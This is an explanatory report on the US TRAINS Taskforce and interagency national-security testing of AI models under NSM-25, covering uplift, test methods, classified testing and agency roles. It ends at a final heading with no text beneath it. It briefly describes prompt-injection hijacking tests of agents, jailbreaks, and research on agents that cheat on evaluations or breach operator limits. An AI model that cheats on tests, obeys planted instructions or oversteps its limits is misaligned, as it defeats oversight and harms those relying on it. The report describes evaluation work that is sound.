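# The TRAINS Taskforce and Interagency National-Security Testing of AI Models

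## What national-security testing of AI models involves

The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce is a group of United States government agencies that tests advanced AI models for dangers to national security. The US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a small body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), set it up in November 2024. AISI became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and continued to lead the taskforce. By May 2026, the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. In 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI.

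### Uplift

The taskforce is concerned mainly with frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Such a model can explain a chemical reaction or find a flaw in a program, which could help an attacker as well as a student or an engineer. Testers try to determine whether the model gives someone material help toward a cyberattack, or toward a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, beyond what that person could do without it. This extra help is called "uplift".

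How much uplift a model gives depends on the baseline. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) defines uplift as assistance beyond the user's existing knowledge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten members including the United States, uses a tougher comparison. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets the baseline as the status quo, such as an internet search. A model that recites a textbook page to someone who has never opened the textbook gives uplift under the first definition, but next to none compared with a search engine, because the person could have found the page online. The tougher comparison is more useful for policy, since withholding the model would not stop that person from getting the information.

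Uplift also depends on the user. A novice may gain a great deal from step-by-step advice that a trained chemist would find elementary, and a state weapons program might gain nothing. A finding of "no uplift" therefore means little until the tester names the user, the task and the baseline. NIST wrote in a post on measurement science that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. Federal guidance on uplift is very new. NIST's first public draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), opened for comment on November 24, 2026, two years after the taskforce began.

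### The kinds of test, from cheap to expensive

The least expensive test is an automatically graded exam. Testers give the model hundreds of multiple-choice or open-ended questions, and a program (often a second language model) grades the answers. DualChem, which Scale AI developed in partnership with CAISI and published in October 2026, is one example. Experts wrote 600 questions on molecular design, synthesis procedures and related subjects, and evaluators with Ph.D.-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions are deliberately ambiguous. One might concern how to synthesize a protein, a process that could lead to a good material or a bad one. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, and FedScoop reports that they generally answered about half the questions correctly, with the best scoring about 67 percent. FedScoop credits this work to Scale and CAISI, so it is evidence of what CAISI does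 and only indirect evidence of what the taskforce does.

An exam like this is good for ranking models and for noticing when a new one knows much more than the last, but it has several weaknesses. A model may have seen the questions in training, which is why Scale keeps DualChem's private. Once all the best models score near the top, their scores no longer distinguish them. The International Network also warns that designers who have decided on automatic grading will tend to test whatever a machine can score. In weapons work, that probably means more recall of facts and less practical skill. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, told FedScoop that the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get, but no novice takes the exam. The 67 percent score can indicate uplift only when compared with what a novice with a search engine would score on the same questions. NIST's *Towards Best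 Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft open for comment until March 2026, says that even for these exams, consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

Agent tasks take more work to prepare than exams because someone has to build an environment for the model to act in. The testers give the model tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and a goal, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and then check whether it achieved the goal. The model has to carry out a whole chain of steps rather than just describe them, as in an exam. To test whether an attacker can hijack an AI agent by planting instructions in the material it reads, for example, CAISI built a replica of the Google Workspace office suite from scratch. According to slides NIST (2026) presented that March, CAISI then used language models to generate thousands of realistic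 user files to fill it.

Simulations leave out parts of real operations. A practice network often has no alert defenders, and no software environment includes the laboratory work needed to make a chemical or biological weapon. A model's score also depends on the software that connects it to its tools. Scores can be too low, but they can also be too high if an agent cheats, and CAISI has published research on agents that try to cheat on standardized evaluations.

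In expert red-teaming, specialists deliberately try to draw harmful output or behavior from a system. A virologist or a professional hacker may spend days with one model, following up partial answers and trying new approaches. An expert can tell a plan that would work from one that only sounds right, even on a problem that no test writer anticipated. A red team cannot prove a model safe, because another team, or the same team with another week, might have succeeded. Output also varies from run to run, so testers often need several trials to find a fault, as Spring and Bawa discuss in *AI Red Teaming*, written for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They use "red teaming" more loosely, for any third-party safety and security evaluation of an AI system, so the term in a government document does not necessarily mean that experts spent days attacking a model. CAISI has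 automated some of the work with a search program that generates attacks, keeps the better ones and refines them. The effort the program needs is used to measure how hard the model is to exploit.

Only a controlled trial with human participants measures uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups and give both the same task and internet access, but only one group can use the model. The difference in success between the groups is the uplift. Because researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a nerve agent, the task has to be a harmless substitute, and how well it predicts success at the real task is a matter of judgment.

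These studies may also need many participants to detect a model's effect. Suppose 10 of 100 people succeed with the internet alone and 15 of 100 succeed with the model, a 50 percent increase. A gap at least that large would turn up by chance more than a quarter of the time even if the model made no difference. Researchers would need nearly 700 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of this size at the usual 5 percent significance level. Recruiting and supervising them could take months, and by then the developer may have released a newer model. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners for *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* and identified methodological problems at every stage of such studies. The remedies they document include standardized libraries of tasks and evaluation software with fixed, recorded versions.

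Given these costs, it makes sense to screen models with automated exams first and save the experts and volunteers for the subjects where a model scores high. The International Network recommends a similar "layered" approach that combines automated tests with other kinds.

### With safeguards and without

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and often add filters that block the requests or the answers. If a model refuses 80 of 100 questions about pathogens, a tester can't tell whether its low score reflects a lack of knowledge or only the refusals. Testers can reword the questions to try to get answers, but they may still underestimate what the model can do. Testing a copy without the safeguards avoids most of this problem. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports CAISI's statement that developers often provide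 models with reduced or removed safeguards for national-security testing.

Testing a copy of the model without its safeguards gives an idea of the damage possible if those safeguards fail. Users find wordings that get around a refusal ("jailbreaks"), and a thief could steal the model's files. If the developer has published those files, anyone with the skill can retrain the model to comply. Testing the released version shows what a member of the public can get from it today, and how hard a determined person must work to get more.

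Neither result is very useful alone. If the stripped model gives no uplift toward a nerve agent, the quality of its filters on that subject hardly matters. If it gives a great deal, the public depends on the filters for protection, and a jailbreak that takes only an afternoon is a serious problem. DualChem gives some reason to doubt how well models handle such requests. The models usually answered even when they had recognized a question as potentially dual-use, and Sehwag's team did not find the expected pattern of more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low. CAISI's agreements with developers waive the terms of service that would otherwise prevent testers from looking for jailbreaks.

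Testing a model stripped of safeguards has its own hazards, especially when the model acts as an agent. In October 2026, NIST and CISA, with the National Security Agency (NSA), issued ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. According to *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026), the practices apply particularly to unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. They address cases where an agent takes significant actions without instruction and breaches its operator's limits. The practices cover monitoring agents, shutting them down, strengthening containment before restarting them, and notifying the government.

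### Why one agency is not enough

Companies own the models, so a government tester starts by asking for access. The October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI (NSM-25) made AISI the companies' main contact for testing, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. But CAISI has a budget of only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its official role is to lead *unclassified* evaluations, according to NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples but not nuclear weapons. NIST does not give a reason, but the likely one is that the Energy Department has the knowledge needed to test for nuclear weapons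 risks.

Secret information about threats is also scattered. To judge whether a model would bring a hostile group closer to a weapon, a tester has to know how close the group already is. This baseline for uplift can be secret, and intelligence agencies do not publish it.

The taskforce's founding members each hold some part of what is missing:

- The Defense Department, which runs the armed forces, takes part through the NSA and through its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the military use of data and AI.
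- The NSA, an agency within the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, and its AI Security Center (by October 2026 the Super Intelligence Security Center) handles AI testing.
- The Energy Department is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons through its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), and it brought in ten of its national laboratories, including Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, as PNNL (2024) announced.
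- The Department of Homeland Security works to protect the country from terrorism and other threats at home.
- CISA, which is part of Homeland Security, helps to defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure such as power and water.
- The National Institutes of Health, in the Department of Health and Human Services, conducts and funds biomedical research.

### A question with a secret answer

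Secrecy limits who can run a test and on which computers. A security clearance is the government's decision, after a background investigation, to trust a person with secrets up to a given level. A person with a clearance still needs a work-related reason to see any particular secret. Classified information may go only on computer systems that the government has approved for it, which are separate from the public internet. A company's ordinary data center is not approved, so a tester may not type a secret into a chatbot that runs there.

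Information about nuclear weapons falls under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act. The act defines a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that goes into them, and the use of that material to produce energy. Most government secrets are secret because an official decided to classify them, but Restricted Data is commonly described as "born secret" because it is restricted from the start, and it stays so until the government removes it from the category. The Energy Department has its own clearances for access, known as Q and L.

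Suppose published books disagree about a measurement in the design of a bomb, and a tester wants to know whether a model can tell good information from bad. The tester writes a multiple-choice question asking which of four published figures is closest to the truth. All four figures are public, but the correct choice is Restricted Data because it tells the reader something that otherwise only a weapon designer would know. The answer key is therefore secret, only cleared people may write it or use it to mark answers, and the marking has to happen on an approved system. The score may be secret as well, because if the tester tells the company that its model got the question right, and the company kept the model's answer, the company now knows the figure.

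One way around this is to copy the model onto a classified system and run the whole test there, which the agreements that Digital Watch describes would allow. The other is to write unclassified questions on neighboring subjects. Any cooperating company can run these on its own machines, but a good score is weaker evidence of what the model knows about the bomb.

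## The October 2024 memorandum that divided testing among agencies

On October 24, 2024, twelve days before the presidential election, President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), published as the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Biden had asked officials to prepare it a year earlier in Executive Order 14110, his general order on AI. The memorandum gives orders to federal agencies and does not bind private companies. Section 3.3, about a fifth of the public text, covers the testing of companies' models. The rest deals with other matters, such as how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should adopt AI. A classified annex may contain further orders about testing.

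Some of the work had begun before the memorandum. NIST had published draft guidance on misuse in July 2024, and AISI had signed agreements with two companies in August to test their models before and after release, according to Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). MeriTalk's *White House Unveils AI Guidance for National Security, Bolstering AISI* identifies the companies as Anthropic and OpenAI. NNSA had been red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet since April, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). These efforts lacked a settled division of labor. A senior official told CSIS that NSM-25 served as "a formal charter" for AISI.

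### Who was to test what

AISI was to act as the companies' main contact, arrange voluntary testing of frontier models before and after release, and lead the unclassified testing before release. That testing was to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", roughly a model's ability to act without human direction. AISI could also examine risks to privacy, free expression and civil rights where appropriate.

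Biden's memorandum expressly excluded nuclear risk from AISI's testing and put the Energy Department in charge of both unclassified and classified nuclear tests. This makes sense because the answers to even public questions about nuclear weapons can be secret.

The memorandum divided cybersecurity testing by classification rather than by subject. AISI was responsible for the unclassified tests, and the NSA's AI Security Center had 120 days to develop "rapid systematic classified testing" of whether models could detect, generate or worsen offensive cyber threats. The NSA's tests had to assess how much a model could speed up offensive operations if misused.

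The memorandum gave the Department of Energy the most detailed instructions. Working mainly through NNSA, the department was to "seek to develop" a system for testing nuclear and radiological risks, also within 120 days. (A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) The system needed computers that could run both classified and unclassified tests, including tests that used Restricted Data. It also needed automated exams, which staff would update regularly, and an interface for human red-teamers. Energy had to work out the technical and legal arrangements for quickly and securely bringing in government models, companies' proprietary models and open-weight models, whose files anyone can download.

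The Energy Department's testers were to examine each model without significant changes and then, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. Testing a fine-tuned copy better shows what a hostile state could do with a stolen model, because the state would probably modify it.

Chemical and biological testing was to move more slowly. Energy, Homeland Security and AISI had 210 days to consult the Defense Department and agree on a roadmap for classified evaluations. Energy had 270 days to set up a pilot project with the staff and facilities to run such tests. Homeland Security was to supply information about threats, judge whether proposed tests were feasible and help interpret the results.

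No agency had clear overall charge of testing for chemical and biological threats, and descriptions of the memorandum differ accordingly. *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government’s Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024) describes Homeland Security as responsible for these threats. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* says that Energy's tasks include coordinating assessments of them across the government. Neither description quite matches section 3.3 of the memorandum, under which the two departments and AISI share the roadmap. Section 3.3 does not name the Department of Health and Human Services as a participant in the classified evaluations, but the department's National Institutes of Health joined the taskforce a month later.

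CISA had no new tests to build. Its job was to keep applying AISI's guidance to critical infrastructure, under an earlier memorandum.

| Domain | Lead agency | Classified or not | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and autonomy | AISI | Unclassified | April 22, 2025, for preliminary tests of at least two models |
| Offensive cyber threats | NSA, through its AI Security Center | Classified | February 21, 2025, for the ability to test |
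| Nuclear and radiological risks | Energy, mainly through NNSA | Both | February 21, 2025, for the ability to test; April 22, 2025, for initial evaluations |
| Chemical and biological threats: roadmap | Energy, Homeland Security and AISI together | Classified tests, still at the planning stage | May 22, 2025 |
| Chemical and biological threats: pilot project | Energy | Classified | July 21, 2025 |
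| Critical infrastructure | CISA | No separate tests; CISA applies AISI's guidance | None; continuing task |

### Deadlines for another president

Every date in the table fell after Donald Trump took office on January 20, 2025, the earliest by 32 days. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Vivek Chilukuri pointed out that any deadline after the inauguration depended on the next administration "choosing to take up the baton". Trump did not formally rescind NSM-25 until June 2026, so the tasks remained formally in force throughout 2025, though agencies can ignore a previous president's orders even if nobody rescinds them.

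The best public evidence concerns AISI's task of testing two models. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that AISI and the UK institute tested o1 and shared their findings with OpenAI before the model's release on December 5, 2024. The tests covered cyber capabilities, biology, and software and AI development. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes similar earlier work by the two institutes on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on October 22, two days before Biden signed the memorandum.

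On a strict reading, only the o1 test counts toward the deadline, because AISI had tested Claude before Biden set the task. On a loose reading, AISI may not have had to finish any tests, because Biden told it to "pursue" them, subject to the companies' cooperation. AISI may also have tested other models without publishing the results. It is probably fairest to say that AISI was already doing what Biden asked for and had mostly done it by the end of 2024, months before the deadline.

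The o1 test also shows agencies working together much as Biden intended. Specialists from the NSA and CISA helped with the cyber tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. All four belonged to the taskforce, which AISI had announced two weeks before o1 came out. NIST credits the agencies but does not mention the taskforce, so AISI could have arranged the help through the taskforce or by asking each agency directly.

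AISI also had to recommend benchmarks for general abilities such as mathematics, programming and reasoning by April 22, 2025. By the same date, it had to issue guidance for developers on testing models and managing their risks, including how to measure abilities relevant to biological and chemical weapons and how to check that safeguards work. AISI could build on the July 2024 draft for this guidance.

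The remaining deadlines are much harder to check from outside. The NSA and the Energy Department could acquire the ability required of them without announcing it. The chemical and biological roadmap was to go to the president's national security adviser, and Biden did not order anyone to publish it. A lack of news is therefore weak evidence that an agency missed its deadline.

Energy may have had trouble building the capacity for rapid evaluation that Biden had told it to develop. The federal Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for agencies to update their computer systems, awarded NNSA $28.4 million for three projects. One reason was that limited AI infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats", according to the fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*. The fund's description is undated,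 so it does not show whether Energy was late in February 2025.

### How the agencies were to share results

Because several agencies would be testing AI systems, Biden gave AISI the job of combining their results. Any agency that conducted or funded safety tests of AI systems had to send AISI the results within 30 days of finishing the tests, while respecting the protections for classified and controlled information. An AISI employee without the right clearance or an approved computer might therefore receive only a summary or nothing useful.

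Other agencies had to report to AISI, but AISI had to share its preliminary test results with them only "as appropriate".

If any agency concluded that someone could use a model's capabilities to significantly harm public safety, AISI would also be the main point of contact for telling the developer and recommending ways to reduce the risk. This rule spares the developer from receiving different warnings from several agencies, but it also means that a civilian office has to pass on conclusions that it may not have reached itself and may not be free to explain.

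The memorandum required AISI and the Energy Department to report annually to the president through the national security adviser, with the first reports due on July 21, 2025. AISI had to summarize the safety assessments it had done or received, including whether the models had needed fixes and how well the fixes had worked. Energy had to cover its nuclear and radiological evaluations and recommend any corrective action, including steps to keep Restricted Data from leaking. Both agencies also had to judge whether their testing methods were good enough. By the time the first reports were due, AISI had become CAISI. The NSA did not have to write a separate report on its model tests, though a later section of NSM-25 required it to account for its activities under the whole memorandum.

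Section 3.3 dealt with what outsiders might do with a model, and Biden treated the government's own use of AI separately. If the Defense Department wanted a model for intelligence analysis, the department, not AISI, was responsible for evaluating it for that purpose. Agencies could also test a model before its release to decide whether to buy it. The government might therefore test the same model for dangerous misuse and for its usefulness to an agency at the same time. It is unclear whether an agency had to send AISI its results from testing a model's usefulness. The 30-day rule has no explicit exception for purchases, but an agency could argue that checking a product's suitability is not safety testing.

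### One model's path through the system

To see how the parts fit together, suppose a company wants to release a new model in 70 days, NSM-25 is still in force, and every agency has met its deadlines.

1. **Day 0.** The company contacts AISI and offers early access. It has no duty to do so. If it kept the model to itself, AISI could still seek to test it after release, but by then the public would have it too.
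2. **Days 1 to 14.** AISI begins its unclassified tests. The model does about as well as its predecessor on biology questions but much better at breaking into practice computer networks. AISI tells the NSA and Energy about the model, and the company agrees to classified testing, which is also voluntary. Lawyers and engineers arrange to move copies onto approved government systems.
3. **Day 14.** NNSA receives its copy at the right level of classification. It now has 30 days to complete an initial nuclear and radiological evaluation, so it must finish by day 44. Its testers try the original model and then a fine-tuned version.
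4. **Meanwhile, at the NSA.** The AI Security Center tests the model against secret knowledge of real attacks. Biden asked for "rapid" testing here but set no number of days for each model.
5. **Chemical and biological tests.** AISI's early results give no great cause for concern. If they had, AISI could have asked Energy's pilot project to run a classified test, with Homeland Security helping to interpret the result.
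6. **Day 50.** The NSA concludes that the model could greatly speed up attacks on a kind of equipment that water companies use. The details are secret because they would reveal a weakness that the equipment's maker has not fixed. AISI warns the company that the model is dangerous in this area and recommends stronger safeguards, but perhaps cannot give an example.
7. **Day 70.** The company decides what to do. It can add filters, postpone the release or go ahead as planned. No one at AISI, the NSA or Energy can order it to wait.
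8. **Day 74.** This is the last day on which Energy can send its results to AISI, if it took the full 30 days to test the model and another 30 to share the findings. The model may have been public for four days.
9. **The following July.** AISI summarizes the case in its annual report to the president, including whether any new safeguards worked. Energy describes its nuclear findings in a report of its own.

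The dates in this example are invented, but the two 30-day periods come from NSM-25. Together they give Energy 60 days from receiving a model to tell AISI what it found, and transferring the model takes extra time. Energy could report an alarming result the same day, but an agency could also follow every rule and deliver its findings after the model's release. Biden required AISI to give feedback before release on the risks it found in its own preliminary tests, but he did not clearly extend this duty to other agencies' results.

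### The case for the design

Linking a civilian office to classified testing had practical advantages. A company could deal with one office instead of working out which agency handled which danger, and it didn't have to go to an intelligence agency first. Classified information could stay with the agencies that already held it.

Caleb Withers, an AI researcher at the same think tank as Chilukuri, explained in the CNAS commentary why the classified half was necessary. Good data about a specific task can make a model much better at it, and governments own much of that data for many national-security tasks. A tester without it may underestimate what the model could do for a foreign government that has similar data. Withers also welcomed Biden's order for an "enduring capability" at AISI, because many items in the 2023 executive order had been one-time reports and initiatives.

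The technology trade association ITI also praised AISI's prominent role and expected it to encourage cooperation between companies and the government, as Parrish and colleagues reported in November 2024. The tests of o1 and Claude give this expectation some support, because OpenAI and Anthropic let the government test their models before release although the law did not require it.

### Where it could fail

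Cooperation by two companies does not guarantee that others will cooperate, or that the same two will when a test might delay an important product. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from AI, called in its *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024) for the government to replace voluntary commitments with "compulsory requirements for safe AI". A compulsory system would reach reluctant companies that AISI could not. But Biden could not create one simply by giving orders to agencies, and a willing company may hand over more than the law would require, such as a copy of its model without safeguards.

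A separate weakness is that the government had no power to delay a release, so even a company that cooperated fully in testing would make the final decision. In many cases that might not matter, because a company that learns its model could help someone attack a water system has its reputation to protect, and probably its legal position too. The difficult case is when government testers see a serious danger but the company thinks its filters are adequate and a competitor is about to release a similar model. Under Biden's memorandum, AISI could then only make a recommendation.

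Secrecy makes that disagreement more likely. A company's engineers will reasonably want to see the prompt that produced the dangerous answer, to reproduce the fault and check their fix. If the government cannot show it to them, they have to take the warning on trust. Government experts might get around this by helping to build the safeguard. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a classifier that NNSA and Anthropic later developed to sort nuclear-related conversations into concerning and harmless ones. That took a close partnership, which an agency could hardly arrange in the last three weeks before a release.

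Others doubted that the government was technically ready. The Center for Excellence in Government Cybersecurity Risk Management and Resilience at George Mason University argued that no test environment could adequately show how AI systems fail in unpredictable or hostile conditions. Funding was another constraint, because NSM-25 gave agencies tasks "subject to the availability of appropriations", which only Congress can make.

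A foreign government could also mistake classified testing for a weapons program. To find out whether a model helps to make a biological weapon, government scientists have to think through in secret how someone would make one. Withers warned about this danger, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) lists safeguards against such misunderstandings among the roadmap's subjects.

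According to Parrish and colleagues, the American Civil Liberties Union complained that national-security agencies were "left to police themselves". The complaint was mainly about the agencies' own use of AI, but part of it also applies to section 3.3. The annual reports were for the president and other agencies, so the public had no guaranteed way to learn whether the testing was good.

NSM-25 did not create a committee to run the testing it divided among agencies. It did create an AI National Security Coordination Group, under the chief AI officers of the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. But that group was for the government's own use of AI on national-security systems, and the agencies required to form it did not include the Commerce Department, AISI's parent. For tests of companies' models, the public text only required agencies to act "in coordination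 with" AISI. AISI set up the TRAINS Taskforce less than a month later, and NIST presented it as a way to put the memorandum's government-wide approach into practice.

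## The taskforce from its founding to its place in CAISI

On November 20, 2024, AISI announced the TRAINS Taskforce, 27 days after Biden signed NSM-25 and 61 days before he left office. The International Network opened its first meeting in San Francisco the same day, MeriTalk reported.

AISI chaired the taskforce, and the other founding members came from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Energy Department brought ten of its 17 national laboratories. NIST's announcement, as posted on the Energy Department's website, lists them as Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are NNSA's three weapons laboratories, which design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons. The other seven are better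 known for energy research and basic science, though several also do substantial security work.

The NSA was the only intelligence agency on the list. Energy and Homeland Security have intelligence offices that might take part through their departments, but NIST did not mention the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence or the FBI, which investigates plots involving weapons of mass destruction. The agencies it left out hold much of the secret information about threats that testers need as a baseline for measuring uplift.

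The taskforce covered radiological and nuclear security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and "conventional military capabilities", and NIST's list was not exhaustive. Although AISI chaired the taskforce, its own testing was narrower, since Biden had excluded nuclear risk from it. NIST did not explain what it meant by conventional military capabilities, but help with designing a missile or planning a drone attack would fit.

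NIST promised that the members would develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks, conduct joint risk assessments and hold red-teaming exercises, using their own experts, equipment and money. A risk assessment goes further than a test. Suppose a model does well on questions about growing a virus. To decide how much that score matters, the government also needs to know which laboratory steps still defeat most beginners, which NIH scientists might know, and whether any group is trying to grow the virus, which Homeland Security might know.

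PNNL said it sent Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who led the laboratory's investment in generative AI, to the taskforce. Baweja saw the taskforce as a chance for AI safety experts to evaluate models before deployment and work out whether people could use them for harm. Hodas wanted to learn which safeguards new models might need. A psychologist can be useful in work on weapons because measuring uplift with human volunteers requires people who can design such experiments. Neither Baweja nor Hodas described a particular test.

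### The end of Executive Order 14110

The taskforce's prospects looked poor from the start. Trump had said he would repeal Executive Order 14110, Biden's general order on AI, and Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* reported that AISI's future was in doubt. According to MeriTalk, Congress was trying to write AISI into law because repealing the order might jeopardize the institute.

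Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. This removed much of the policy behind AISI, but AISI and the taskforce both survived. The order had given tasks to the Commerce Department without naming AISI, which the department announced two days after Biden signed the order. NIST had presented the taskforce as a way of carrying out NSM-25, a memorandum that Trump left in force until June 2026, so the revocation abolished nothing that the taskforce directly depended on.

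On January 23, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which required officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. The review could have affected the taskforce through AISI, but the administration does not appear to have published a decision about either body.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned AISI, which chaired the taskforce, into CAISI, dropping "safety" from its name. NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that the center would stay inside NIST and serve as companies' main government contact for testing commercial AI systems, a role AISI had already held under NSM-25. MeriTalk later described CAISI as having survived the change of administration with a different name and mission statement.

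The center's official duties include coordinating with other agencies to develop evaluation methods and run evaluations. This closely matches the taskforce's job, though NIST does not name the taskforce there. As examples of partners, NIST lists Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the intelligence community. NIH, a taskforce member, is not on the list, but that may mean nothing because the list only gives examples. The White House office and the wider intelligence community are not known to be taskforce members, so the center may well do some of this work with agencies outside the taskforce.

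### The AI Action Plan

Interagency testing became part of Trump's own policy on July 23, 2025, when the White House released *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan recommended more than 90 actions and named NIST in over 25 of them. It gave CAISI 17 tasks, including coordination between agencies, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a December 2025 recruitment notice.

The plan's recommendation closest to the taskforce's work is that the government "build, maintain, and update as necessary national security-related AI evaluations". The plan gives this job jointly to CAISI, national-security agencies and research institutions. It also recommends that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for national-security risks, in partnership with developers and with agencies that have relevant expertise.

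The White House did not name the taskforce in the plan. In a slide for its advisory committee on March 27, 2026, NIST paired the plan's line about building evaluations with a description of the taskforce. That gave the taskforce grounds to claim it was carrying out Trump's policy as well as Biden's, which probably helped it when Trump rescinded NSM-25 three months later. However, a recommendation in a plan is weaker than an order and does not oblige the Defense Department to take part.

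CAISI and NIST carried out other lines in the plan outside the taskforce. One line calls for guidance to help federal agencies "conduct their own evaluations of AI systems", and CAISI responded with guidelines that any agency can use on its own. Another calls for meetings at least twice a year to "share learnings and best practices on building AI evaluations". For this, NIST held a series of public webinars rather than taskforce meetings, and one webinar drew more than 1,700 registrations. The taskforce was thus one of several ways for agencies to work on evaluation, and the guidelines and webinars were open to non-members.

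### What changed between 2024 and 2026

NIST described the taskforce in some detail in November 2024 and again in the March 2026 slides. In May 2026, it added a short note to the 2024 announcement and mentioned the taskforce in one sentence of a press release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

| | November 2024 announcement | March 2026 slides | May 2026 note and press release |
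|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | AISI | CAISI | CAISI leads and convenes the group |
| Members | AISI; Defense, with the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office; Energy and ten laboratories; Homeland Security, with CISA; NIH | CAISI; Homeland Security, with CISA; Energy; Defense; NSA; NIH | Participants from "more than 10 agencies", without names |
| Concern | National security and public safety | National security | National security |
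| Subjects | Nuclear, radiological, chemical, biological, cyber, critical infrastructure, conventional military and others | "National security domains" | No list |
| Work | New methods and benchmarks, joint risk assessments, red-teaming exercises | Joint research, testing and evaluation; distribution of findings | Taking part in evaluations and giving feedback |

The core of the taskforce hardly changed. An office in NIST still chaired it, and the March 2026 slide listed the same departments that had joined in 2024. The slide listed the NSA separately instead of under the Defense Department. It left out the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the laboratories, but they may still have been members, since their departments' names would cover them on a crowded slide.

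In 2024, NIST wanted the taskforce to deal with both the "national security and public safety implications" of AI, but both 2026 descriptions mention only national security. NIST may have changed only the wording, to suit a new administration. If the taskforce's remit also changed, that could matter for dangers that involve no enemy, such as an AI agent that damages a power company's systems by mistake.

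In the March 2026 slides, NIST also set a goal that it had not announced in 2024. The taskforce would pass its findings to "key partners" among the government's national-security agencies, which could use them in their own work. NIST did not say who the partners were or whether they had to be members of the taskforce. NSM-25, by contrast, had mainly required the agencies to send results to AISI. The taskforce's other two stated goals were to organize collaboration and to use each agency's expertise in evaluations.

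Agencies could use such findings quite differently. CISA might use a finding about a model's hacking ability to warn hospitals. The NSA also collects foreign intelligence, and the Defense Department plans military operations, so their staff might conclude from the same finding that the model would be a useful tool. None of the three goals includes informing the public or Congress. CAISI shares some results with the companies, but confidentially and under separate agreements.

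### Who joined?

The growth to "more than 10 agencies" is the hardest part of this history to explain. In 2024, NIST expected the taskforce to expand across the government. The March 2026 slide shows no expansion, but 38 days later NIST wrote that the group "has continued to expand". New members could have joined in between, or the slide could have left out some that had already joined.

The number of agencies that joined depends on what counts as an agency. The founding announcement covers five departments if Commerce is included, so at least six more departments or independent agencies must have joined to bring the total above ten. If AISI, the Defense Department, its digital and AI office, the NSA, Energy, Homeland Security, CISA and NIH each count as one, the taskforce began with eight and needed only three more. Adding the ten laboratories brings the original total to 18 without any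 new members, but this reading is unlikely because people do not usually call the laboratories agencies and NIST explicitly described an expansion.

NIST also changed its wording. The slide lists "current members", whereas the May note refers to "participants". An agency could perhaps participate by sending an expert to a few meetings without becoming a member.

Another intelligence agency may have joined the taskforce, since NIST wrote in December 2025 that CAISI had close partnerships with the intelligence community. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, may also have joined, since it has an agreement with CAISI to support the evaluation of AI models for federal procurement. But neither relationship shows membership, because an agency can work with CAISI without joining the taskforce.

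### Charter, staff, money and law

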